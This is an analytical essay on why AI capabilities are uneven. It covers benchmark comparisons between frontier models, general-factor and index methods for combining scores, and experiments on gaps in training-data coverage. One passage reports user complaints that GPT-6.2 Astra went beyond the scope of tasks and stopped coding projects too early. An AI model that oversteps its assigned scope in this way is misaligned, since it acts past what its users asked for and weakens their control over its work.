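Models from rival companies differ in their relative strengths as well as their overall ability. In OpenAI's September table, Astra leads Fable 5.1 by about ten points or more in research mathematics, scientific computing and business workflows. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Fable 5.1 leads 65.0% to 57.2% when both models can use tools.

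A model can also lead in mathematics but not in software engineering. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index and Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra set a record of 170 on a version that uses only mathematics benchmarks, but on the software version it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167.

That last result conflicts with OpenAI's description of Astra as the best model for software engineering. Astra leads Fable 5.1 on all five coding tests where OpenAI's table has scores for both. The table also includes Artificial Analysis's index for coding agents, but it has no score for Fable 5.1 on that index. Artificial Analysis had ranked Fable 5.1 first with a score of 70, three points ahead of Astra. When two models are this close, the choice of tests can decide which one looks better at a skill.

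The leading model still varied by skill in November. In the results that Hindustan Times reports, Fable 5.2 led the software test FrontierSWE v2 with 69.9%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 65.5% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 61.2%. Gemini led AutomationBench with 53.9%, compared with 51.4% for Fable 5.2 and 41.4% for Astra. Claude Mythos 5.2 led Terminal-Bench Science with 74.6%. Mythos is the same underlying model as Fable, but it has fewer safeguards and is intended for approved organisations.

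Small leads deserve little weight. The newspaper gives GPT-6 Astra 68.1% on Terminal-Bench Science, whereas OpenAI's September table has 64.6% for the same model and version of the test. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims a new high on this test, nine points above GPT-6 Astra. That gain would put the new model ahead of Mythos 5.2 if added to 68.1%, but not if added to 64.6%.

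Headline comparisons can also rest on different sets of tasks. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* notes that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered only 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a fallback model was used.

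Users described a split in GPT-6.2 Astra that these scores do not show. Zvi Mowshowitz collected reactions in his newsletter, thezvi, in the days after the launch and described the model as having "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom". Several people working on hard mathematics were delighted. One said it had finished a project he had spent two months on with Claude Opus 5.5. The complaints were mostly about poor judgement, such as misunderstanding what the user wanted or going beyond the scope of a task. Every, a company whose 30-person team tests new models on its daily work, reported that nobody who tried the model switched back to it. The team found that the model's writing had got worse and said it stopped too early on larger coding projects.

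These are anecdotes from people who chose to comment, and they do not all agree. One user found the model much better than Claude at writing clearly. OpenAI also says that the new model's writing is more direct and contains less filler. Still, user reports and benchmark results could plausibly differ because a benchmark task normally comes with clear instructions and a fixed standard of success, so the test maker has already decided what is wanted. Users who got good results often did the same by giving Astra a narrow assignment under another model's direction. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded at the launch that the company had more work to do to make the models "nice to work with".

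Fable 5.2 had a warmer reception but a similar label. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thezvi reports that Ethan Mollick, who worked on the study of consultants, called Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI".

### Gaps that closed

Some of the best-known weaknesses lasted only a year or so. ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, to resist memorisation. The best score was about 3% in May 2025. *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) lists scores for December 2025 of 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 52.9% for GPT-5.2. GPT-6 Astra reached 95.0% in September 2026. In November, ARC Prize gave GPT-6.2 Astra a score of 95.8%, at a cost of 50 cents per puzzle, as thezvi reports.

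Scores in research-level mathematics also rose sharply. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Astra has since scored 97.6%. Epoch AI corrected the problem set between the two results, so they are not strictly comparable, but the corrections cannot account for a rise of that size. GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 all scored between 73% and 88% on the corrected version, so the improvement did not depend on one company's methods.

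Less well-known gaps have closed even faster. In one test in OpenAI's table, models turn printed string quartets into digital notation and are scored on how closely the result matches the original, with 1 as a perfect match. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.19 and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.84. On a test of finding specific passages in extremely long texts, the score rose from 73.8% to 96.3%.

A closed gap is evidence that the weakness was not permanent, but it does not show how the developers removed it. They may have trained on similar tasks, or the skill may have come from a broader improvement. Test makers also design new benchmarks around what current models get wrong and retire the ones that models have mastered. So there will always be a list of current weaknesses, even during rapid progress, and the list is little evidence of whether systems are becoming more or less even.

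In the table below, a dash means the source gives no human score for comparison. Percentages in different rows are not on the same scale, and newer models may have done better since the dates shown.

| Skill | Best reported result | Human baseline | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving that primes keep occurring close together | Within 186, with help from GPT-6 Astra | Within 240 | September 2026 | OpenAI |
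| Research-level mathematics (FrontierMath Tier 4, v2) | 97.6%, GPT-6 Astra | – | September 2026 | OpenAI |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 95.8%, GPT-6.2 Astra | – | November 2026 | thezvi |
| Exploiting recent software flaws (ExploitBench, June–August) | 39.0%, GPT-6 Astra | – | September 2026 | OpenAI |
| Software engineering (FrontierSWE v2) | 69.9%, Claude Fable 5.2 | – | November 2026 | Hindustan Times |
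| Hard academic questions, with tools (Humanity's Last Exam) | 65.0%, Claude Fable 5.1 | – | September 2026 | OpenAI |
| Ordinary computer work (OSWorld) | 66.3% | About 72% | 2026 report | Stanford HAI |
| Longer computer tasks, partial credit (OSWorld 2.0) | 72.6%, GPT-6 Astra | – | September 2026 | OpenAI |
| Business workflows (AutomationBench) | 53.9%, Gemini 4 Carbon | – | November 2026 | Hindustan Times |
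| Controlling a simulated robot (RoboDojo) | 64.9%, Claude Fable 5.2 | – | November 2026 | Hindustan Times |
| Real household tasks by robots | 12% | – | 2026 report | Stanford HAI |
| Driving a 134.7-metre cone course, general models only | Completed in 5 min 22 s, GPT-6 Astra | – | September 2026 | 钛媒体 |

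## Why benchmark scores rise together all the same

Models that score high on one benchmark tend to score high on most others, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that separate skills improve at their own pace. Epoch AI compared how more than a dozen benchmarks rank the same models, using rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks from the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. On average, then, a test from another field predicts a model's rank nearly as well as a second test from the same field.

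### From correlations to a general factor

Researchers summarise such correlations with two related methods. Both start from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Researchers make the columns comparable by converting the scores to z-scores, measured from the average model instead of the average person.

In principal component analysis, they then look for the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. This sum is the first component. If all K benchmarks correlate with each other at r, the first component's share of the total variation is

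share = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

With twelve benchmarks, the first principal component explains 8% of the variance in scores if the benchmarks are unrelated and 100% if they correlate perfectly. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used scores on twelve benchmarks from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard for 96 configurations, each one model at one reasoning setting. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79. If every pair had exactly that correlation, the first component would explain 81% of the variance, and it actually explained 79.4%. A large first component therefore mostly reflects the high correlations.

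Factor analysis adds a hypothesis about where the correlations come from. In its simplest form, the standardised score z of model m on benchmark b has one part that depends on a shared quantity and one part that does not:

z = λ_b·g_m + u_mb

Here g_m is the model's level on the general factor, λ_b is the benchmark's loading, or how closely its scores follow that factor, and u_mb is everything else, including luck and any skill that only this benchmark requires. Under this hypothesis, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a factor analysis of 156 models on ten benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every loading was above 0.76, which implies a correlation of at least 0.58 between any two benchmarks.

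Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, studied 591 models on twelve tests and found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance in scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, summarises them as concluding that the scores were evidence of achievement more than of intelligence. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto used the pattern to predict performance in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). Forecasts of how performance grows with computing power had often used only three to five models from a single family. The researchers reduced public benchmark scores to a few components, which let them combine data from many families and predict how models would do on other tasks.

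Some analyses find more than one factor. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Zhu cites an analysis of 60 models on 44 benchmarks that found eight. The number depends partly on the rule for deciding how many factors to keep. A strict rule keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variation than random data would produce. In Zhu's data, the first component accounted for as much variation as 9.53 benchmarks, above the random-data limit of 1.79. The second accounted for only 0.91, below its limit of 1.57, so the rule kept only the first.

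### The Epoch Capabilities Index

These methods work best when every model has a score on every benchmark. In practice, most of the table is empty, because few people run old tests on new models or new tests on old ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to get around this. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations. They assumed that scores follow an S-shaped curve:

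score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b·(C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope is steep when a benchmark's questions are about equally hard, since a model that can solve one can solve most of them. A fitting program adjusts the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Models tested on both an old and a new benchmark link the two, so the index can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

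On the original scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, GPT-4 would score 31% and GPT-5 79%. On another with the same difficulty but a slope of 6, they would score 8% and 98%. The same gain in capability raises the score by 48 points on the first benchmark and 90 on the second.

Unequal gains, like those between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, are therefore compatible with a single underlying capability, within limits. Converting each score s to ln(s/(1 − s)) turns the S-curve into a straight line, so the gain between two models equals the benchmark's slope times their difference in capability. The ratio between the gains on two benchmarks should then be the same for every pair of models. On this scale, Astra gained 2.12 over Sol on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 0.02 on LifeSciBench. Even if the true gain on LifeSciBench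 was three percentage points and chance hid it, a single capability could explain both gains only if FrontierMath's slope were about 17 times as steep as LifeSciBench's. Unless faulty questions hold the LifeSciBench score down, the simpler explanation is that Astra improved more at mathematics than at the life sciences.

The single number predicts benchmark scores well across many models. Ho and colleagues found that its predictions had an average R² of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40 (an R² of 1 would be a perfect match). They acknowledge that one number cannot capture everything a model can do, and say they chose it for simplicity.

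According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the newer version of the index includes 41 benchmarks and is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a ten-point jump should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that modelling assumptions determine the size of the steps, as they do for IQ. The objection seems right, since a different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others, so the order of the models is more reliable than the distances between them.

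### Correlation between models and transfer within one

Suppose three generations of a model score 20, 50 and 80 in mathematics and 10, 20 and 30 in clock reading. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, and a single component accounts for all the variation, even though mathematics improved three times as fast, by 30 points a generation instead of 10. The first step of the analysis, standardising the scores, removes that difference. The standard deviations are 30 and 10, so both sets of scores become −1, 0 and 1.

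The distance from human performance disappears too. If people average 60 in mathematics and 90 in clock reading, the newest model is 20 points ahead of them in mathematics and 60 points behind in clock reading. A general factor describes how models differ from each other, whereas Morris and colleagues' jaggedness index describes how one model differs from people, so a strong general factor can coexist with a very uneven profile.

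The scores also don't show why clock reading improved. Perhaps the developer added both mathematics problems and labelled pictures of clocks to the training data before each release. Without the pictures, clock reading might have stayed at 10. Or perhaps there were no pictures, and better mathematical reasoning helped the model work out the angles of the hands. Either explanation would produce the same table, but only the second involves transfer from mathematics, and it takes a training experiment to tell which is correct.

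A weak correlation does not rule out transfer either. If ten models all had the same mathematics training and each gained 20 points in clock reading from it, the gain would not affect the correlation between mathematics and clock-reading scores, because it would be the same for every model.

Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies correlate because both grow with age, even though bigger shoes don't improve vocabulary. Release date plays a partly similar role for AI models, and Zhu found that it accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor. Model size is another common cause. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) concluded that the dominant factor in results from the Open LLM Leaderboard was largely a proxy for size. According to Zhu, the average correlation in that data fell from 0.64 to 0.48 once Kearns had removed the effect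 of size, so size explained some of the correlation but far from all of it. An effect of size is different from both histories of the clock scores, because a larger network may learn more of everything in the same training text without one skill helping another.

The same problem affects comparisons with people. According to Krakauer, the first component typically explains 40–60% of the variance in human test results, but it explained 90% for 19 language models on five benchmarks. The models span several years of rapid progress, which can inflate that share, just as testing five-year-olds together with adults would produce a very large first component. So the higher figure alone doesn't show that abilities are more tightly correlated in models than in people, which would reverse Karpathy's contrast.

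Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that would produce much the same benchmark data. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things.

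Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on the scores behind its index to see what the general factor leaves unexplained. The first component captured about half the variance. The second, which was only borderline significant, gave positive weights to tests in which a model operates a computer or does simulated office work, and negative weights to tests of video understanding, visual physics and very hard mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on coding and multi-step computer tasks, and its models were not also exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI considers this a little evidence for the contingent world.

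Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that Claude's strength in software has persisted across most generations, while its gap in mathematics may be narrowing. In mathematics, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their general score. A change in what Anthropic trained its models on could explain this, but so could a general improvement in reasoning.

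### Which benchmarks and models enter the analysis

A skill cannot appear as a separate factor if no benchmark in the analysis tests it. Zhu set aside the only benchmark with images because too few models had a score on it, so the remaining twelve could not have revealed a separate ability at visual tasks such as clock reading. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* states that the general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI had to add 34 to build a cybersecurity version. Ho and colleagues suspect that their selection leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They also point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without any change in the models.

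*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* acknowledges that its result supports a general capability, but also describes it as a limitation of current testing, since many benchmarks measure the same thing. The paper proposes tests of more distinct, basic abilities instead.

Epoch AI scales the mathematics and software versions of the index to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. GPT-6 Astra's higher score in mathematics than in software therefore shows where it stands relative to other models in each field, but not that AI in general has advanced further in mathematics.

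The correlation between benchmarks depends as much on which models are compared as on which tests are used. Suppose that shared capability contributes a variance of 9 to each of two benchmarks, and that influences specific to each benchmark contribute 1. The correlation is then 9/10, or 0.9. Among the leading models of a single year, which are much closer in capability, the shared variance might be only 1. The correlation would then drop to 1/2, or 0.5, even though the skills are linked in the same way as before. We should therefore expect a weaker shared factor among frontier models whether or not companies are specialising.

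Krakauer found a weaker factor among later models. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among those released between April and September 2024. He attributes the fall to companies taking different technical paths. However, each group contained only seven models, and scores on some of the five benchmarks were close to the maximum, which leaves little variation to correlate. In a still later group the share was 64%, but that group had only four models and four benchmarks, too few to test for significance. No group large enough to test had a statistically significant second factor.

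Krakauer also argues that models trade one skill off against another. After he removed the general component, seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks correlated negatively, with an average of −0.24. Much of this is a product of the arithmetic. The five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the component, so the remainders of each model's five scores must add up to about zero. If those remainders vary by similar amounts, they will correlate at about −0.25 on average, whether or not the models trade off skills. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics correlated positively with graduate-level science, as did school arithmetic with short programming problems, which is weak evidence of two groups of skills beneath the general factor.

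Another approach is to keep all the models and subtract the part of each score that release date predicts. In Krakauer's 19 models, this lowered the first component's share from 90% to 77%. Zhu used a slightly different measure, the general factor's share of the variation the benchmarks have in common, and it fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for that change runs from a rise of about 5 points to a fall of about 33, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. A substantial general factor remains in both analyses, so it is more than a by-product of newer models being better at everything.

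### What a single index can predict

A general factor can be useful for prediction without explaining anything. To test this, Zhu hid four benchmarks of professional work and tool use, one at a time, and predicted each one's scores from the other eleven benchmarks. One of the four was GDPval, which is made up of tasks from paid occupations. Release date and model scale alone accounted for 46% of the variation in the hidden scores. A simple average of the other benchmarks accounted for 77%, and three factors accounted for 81%.

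The extra four points suggest that a single index misses some structure, even though the strict rule yielded only one factor. The advantage is modest, and it reversed with tree-based models, which fitted the data less well. The eleven predictors also included the other three work benchmarks, so the test does not show how well academic scores alone would predict professional work.

Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates, which combine results from many benchmarks, with METR's time horizons. They fitted a straight line relating capability to the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest, where it had an R² of 0.85. The median R² for individual benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. The combined estimates therefore predicted the horizon on METR's mostly software-based tasks better than a typical single benchmark did.

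Much of the success of predictions of this kind comes from large differences between models. Choosing between two current models is harder, and Zhu recommends comparing models released at about the same time. Even then, an average can hide an important difference, as Artificial Analysis's index did with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

An index is least reliable for a skill unlike anything its benchmarks test. Epoch AI suggests finding an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual and checking whether the scores still follow the general factor, which would favour the deep world. But outsiders do not know what the models saw in training, so they cannot be sure which tasks are unusual for the models.

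## Gaps in what the training data cover

A model that learns from examples tends to be accurate on tasks similar to those examples and unreliable on tasks very different from them. Most training text is whatever people happened to write down, so it contains many examples of some tasks and few of others. This would make a model's abilities uneven even if developers never rewarded some kinds of answers more than others.

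### Known points and the gaps between them

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) expresses this idea mathematically. Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, places every task at a position x along a line, with similar tasks close together. Each task's correct answer is a number, and the AI system has the exact answer at certain known points. For a task between two neighbouring known points, a and b, it estimates the answer by drawing a straight line between the answers at a and b.

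The size of the error depends on how much the correct answers vary along the line. Gans assumes that they follow Brownian motion, a continuous random walk. The change in the answer between two tasks is random, with a variance equal to the distance between them. The expected squared error of the guess at x is then

error(x) = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

The error is zero at both known points and largest halfway between them, where it equals a quarter of the gap's length.

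Gans illustrates the effect of unequal gaps with a bridge whose spans are alternately 2 and 8 metres long. The average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 20% of the walk on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average she experiences is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. A walker willing to accept an average of up to 6 metres would cross if told the first figure but not if told the second.

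The same reasoning gives a general result. At a distance d from the left end of a gap of length X, the error is d(X − d)/X. Its average over the whole gap is

(1/X)(X²/2 − X²/3) = X/6

Gans scatters the known points at random with a density of λ, so there are λ of them per unit of length on average. The average gap is then 1/λ, but some gaps are much longer. A randomly drawn task falls in a gap with a probability proportional to the gap's length. With E for the average over all gaps, the average length of the gap around a task is

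E[X²] / E[X] = (2/λ²) / (1/λ) = 2/λ

The average error a user experiences is a sixth of this, or 1/(3λ). Treating the average gap of 1/λ as typical would give 1/(6λ), which is half as much.

The doubling comes entirely from irregular spacing. If the same known points were equally far apart, the experienced error would be 1/(6λ). Spacing them evenly would therefore reduce the error as much as doubling the number of randomly placed points, so developers have good reason to look for the largest gaps in their data instead of simply adding more.

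Doubling λ halves the error but does not change the ratio of experienced error to the error expected from the average gap. In the bridge example, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still spends 80% of her time on the longer ones. Gans suggests that this helps explain why surprising failures persist while benchmark scores improve.

As training data become denser, failures of a fixed severity become rarer. At any density, about 41% of tasks lie in gaps more than twice the average length, but the average itself shrinks as density rises. Suppose a gap causes trouble only if it is longer than twice today's average. Doubling the density, λ, would then cut the share of tasks in such gaps from 41% to 9%.

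Gans shows that a user who could see the gaps, and so avoid them, would always get some benefit from the system, even if its average error were too high for someone relying on it blindly. The consultants in the Boston Consulting Group study were closer to the second kind of user, because they could not reliably tell which tasks GPT-4 could handle.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Gans chose several assumptions to make the mathematics tractable. He places tasks along a single line, but real tasks differ in more ways than a line can represent, although he notes that the inspection paradox also holds in more dimensions. He models the correct answers as Brownian motion, which makes them very rough, and a smoother pattern would make guessing between known points safer. He also gives λ the same value everywhere, but in practice some subjects have thinner coverage than others, which would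 leave regions that stay difficult even for large models.

The assumption that users' tasks are spread evenly along the line is more doubtful. People write a lot about the things they often ask about, so many questions probably fall where known points are dense. The error users experience could then be lower than the average gap suggests. The lower figure, 1/(6λ), counts every gap once, whatever its length. But a benchmark that drew tasks at random from the whole line would measure 1/(3λ), the same error users experience in this model.

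A later version, *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), published by America's National Bureau of Economic Research, makes the narrower claim that error rates in use exceed those on the benchmark exactly when an organisation uses the system most for the tasks it handles worst. Suppose a system gets 2% of contract summaries and 20% of tax questions wrong. On a benchmark with equal numbers of both, its error rate is 11%. A firm whose work is 80% tax questions would have an error rate of 16.4%, and a firm with the opposite mix would have one of 5.6%. Gans therefore wants providers to report performance by type of task, so that each organisation can apply its own weights.

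Neither version explains how to measure the distance between two real tasks. To a person, the kiwi problem with the added remark about small kiwis seems very similar to the original. If a researcher treats a model's failure as proof that the altered problem lies in a gap in the training data, no result could disprove the theory. Testing it requires measuring coverage independently of the model's results, which is simplest when researchers create all the training data themselves.

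### Hard puzzles solved and easy ones failed

In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) used the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. He invented a language of 17 symbols, with one for each tile, one for the empty square and a full stop. Each sentence begins with 16 symbols that give the starting board, then lists the tiles in the order they move, and ends with a full stop when the puzzle is solved.

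A conventional algorithm solved a million random boards. Bhatia then trained a GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT, to predict the next symbol in these solutions. The network had no other training.

He tested it on 3,000 new boards. It reproduced the algorithm's exact moves on 2,996 of them, solved two more by a different route and failed on the other two. It could not have done this by memorising answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards.

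Bhatia then tested the network on a board one move from being solved. It made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that could not move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where the correct output was a full stop. The network had given its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%, so these probabilities did not help identify the errors.

The network was almost perfect on boards of the usual difficulty, but its accuracy collapsed on easier ones because random boards are nearly always well scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million training boards probably included none.

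The design also shows why distance is hard to judge. Every training solution passes through a board that is one move from solved. The training data therefore included such a board about a million times, but always after a long list of moves and almost certainly never as a starting board. A person would see the same position in both cases, but the two were very different inputs to the network, and learning to handle one did not teach it to handle the other.

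This is strong evidence that a gap in coverage can make a model fail at tasks much easier than those it does well. It is weaker evidence about large models, because they learn from many kinds of text, probably including the puzzle's rules and easy examples, and developers train them further in other ways. Large models might have a similar gap for facts so obvious that people seldom write them down, but the experiment does not test this. Once someone finds such a gap, adding suitable examples may be enough to close it.

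### Errors that coverage does not explain

More data is not always enough, even in a small system. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) trained recurrent networks of about 40,000 parameters on an artificial prediction task. Recurrent networks carry an internal state from one step to the next.

In this task, each board contains four weights distributed among five slots. The total weight in the first slot makes the board low, neutral or high. A high board turns a hidden switch on, a low board turns it off, and a neutral board leaves it as it was. The switch sets the chances for the next board:

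| Switch | Low | Neutral | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| On | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The network receives the boards one after another and has to predict these chances. To do so, it must add up the weights in the first slot and keep track of the switch.

Tsiokos trained three networks from different random starting points. Their average error on ordinary sequences was between 0.00007 and 0.00030 bits, on a standard measure of how far predicted probabilities are from the true ones. A predictor that read the current board perfectly but ignored all earlier boards would have an error of 0.0135 bits.

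He then constructed sequences in which up to eight neutral boards followed a low or high one. He scored these by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the predicted probabilities, p, and the true ones, q:

TV = ½ Σ|p − q|

The worst errors of the three networks were 0.250, 0.255 and 0.256. The two rows of the table are exactly 0.25 apart on this measure, so an otherwise perfect predictor with the switch in the wrong position would have an error of 0.25. Each network did at least that badly on its worst sequence. The predictor that ignored earlier boards never had an error above 0.188.

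Gaps in the training data probably explain part of this. The probability of eight neutral boards in a row is about 1 in 65,000, so such runs would have been rare in training. Tsiokos added sequences like these to the training data in a later study, and the errors on long runs were smaller, although other parts of the training had also changed. Errors of up to 0.172 remained, and none of the nine networks trained to predict from the weights alone met his standard for reliability.

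Other experiments changed the number of errors without changing the training data. Tsiokos tested three networks that had also learned to output the slot totals but did not use that output in their predictions. They misclassified 331, 725 and 637 of the 24,435 possible boards. When he connected the output to the prediction, the counts fell to 117, 43 and 39.

The form of the information also mattered. Networks misread 0, 0 and 2 boards when they received the exact totals through a separate input for each possible value, but 317, 121 and 10 when they received the same totals as fractions. Tsiokos concludes that coverage alone does not explain these effects.

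He also found a small case of negative transfer. He took networks that correctly added up the weights for all 1,555 possible sequences in a slot and trained them only on predicting the next board. After a single update, three such networks were correct on 393, 5 and 518 sequences. When he blocked the prediction training from changing the part that did the adding, all 1,555 stayed correct.

These results come from one artificial task, with three training runs per condition. The constructed sequences show where failures occur but not how common they would be in ordinary use. Tsiokos leaves open whether larger systems behave the same way. The safest lesson to apply elsewhere is that a tiny average error does not rule out complete failure on particular inputs.

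### Common and rare versions of the same task

Researchers cannot inspect every example a large language model was trained on, but they can estimate how often a task appears on the internet. McCoy, Yao and colleagues used such estimates in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) to predict where models would fail. They argued that training on next-word prediction would make models better at common tasks than at rare ones of equal complexity. They also expected models to do better when the correct answer was a likely piece of text, even on tasks with only one correct answer.

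One test of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 13, which people often use to hide spoilers in online forums, is about 60 times as common in internet text as a shift of 2. Decoding a shift of 2 is no harder, yet both models did much better with 13.

To vary how likely the answers were, the researchers took sentences from a news site, replaced some words with improbable ones and then shuffled the order. They also compared ordinary Pig Latin, a children's word game, with a rare variant. The table shows some of GPT-4's results.

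| Task | What differed | Common or likely version | Rare or unlikely version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating into Pig Latin | How common the rule is | 42% | 23% |
| Decoding a shift of 13 | How likely the answer is | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | How likely the answer is | 97% | 53% |
| Encoding with a shift of 13 | How likely the input is | 21% | 11% |

The first row is an effect of coverage, because the model had seen fewer examples of the rare rule. The effect of likely answers also needs a second explanation. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an answer given an input is proportional to

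P(input | answer) × P(answer)

If the model had learned the cipher perfectly, only one answer would fit the input and the second term would not matter. When it has learned the cipher only roughly, several answers seem possible, and it tends to output the most probable text. With a shift of 12, GPT-4 decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". The output is fluent, so a reader without the key would have no reason to suspect an error. McCoy and colleagues do not claim that models carry out this calculation, only that it predicts their errors.

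Arithmetic showed a similar contrast. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, which is the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When the researchers asked it to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2.

The researchers used simple prompts to compare easier cases with harder ones, and they did not claim that models could never do the rare tasks. They knew that step-by-step prompting can raise accuracy a lot. Their results left open whether a model trained to reason step by step would still show the pattern.

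McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested an early version of OpenAI's o1. It was much better than earlier models on rare tasks. For example, it formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 100% for first letters. But its accuracy on shift ciphers still depended on how probable the answer was, ranging from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

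The gap between common and rare versions of a task also returned when the task became harder. o1 sorted simple lists about equally well in alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order. When every word began with the letter i, so that the model had to compare later letters, it did substantially better in alphabetical order. On the second-letter acronyms, o1 was nearly perfect but still used far more tokens (the word fragments that models generate) than on ordinary acronyms.

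The o1 model is now two years old, so these accuracies don't show how well current systems perform. But they suggest that training for reasoning can shrink a frequency effect without removing its cause. When accuracy is near 100%, the effect may still appear in harder versions of the task and in the amount of reasoning a model uses.

### Separate skills behind a smooth average

Frequency may also determine the order in which models acquire skills. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that much of what a network learns consists of separate units, called quanta, each of which is either learned or not. A quantum might be a fact or a small skill, such as continuing a numerical sequence. In their model, networks learn the most frequently useful quanta first because these reduce the average error most.

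The hypothesis adds that usefulness falls off in a regular way. The k-th most useful quantum matters for a fraction of predictions

p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

where α is a positive constant. After a network has learned the first n quanta, its remaining avoidable error comes from all the others, and adding up their frequencies gives

L_n − L_∞ ∝ n^−α

Here L_n is the loss, the prediction error that training reduces, and L_∞ is the loss that would remain if the network learned everything. The formula describes a smooth curve, although the network learns each individual skill abruptly. The curve matches the general shape of scaling laws, which describe how average error falls as models and datasets grow.

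Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on 500 artificial subtasks. Each input was a string of ones and zeros with a label identifying its subtask. The network had to tell whether the number of ones in three positions, specific to that subtask, was odd or even. With α set to 0.4, the most common subtask appeared about 630 times as often as the hundredth and 6,000 times as often as the last. During training, the error on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped. The drops came roughly in order of frequency, and together they made the average error fall smoothly.

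A developer who watched only the average would see steady progress and could not tell that rare skills were entirely missing. The experiment does not show that skills are separate in real language, however. The researchers chose the positions for each subtask at random, which guaranteed that learning the positions for one gave no clue to those for another.

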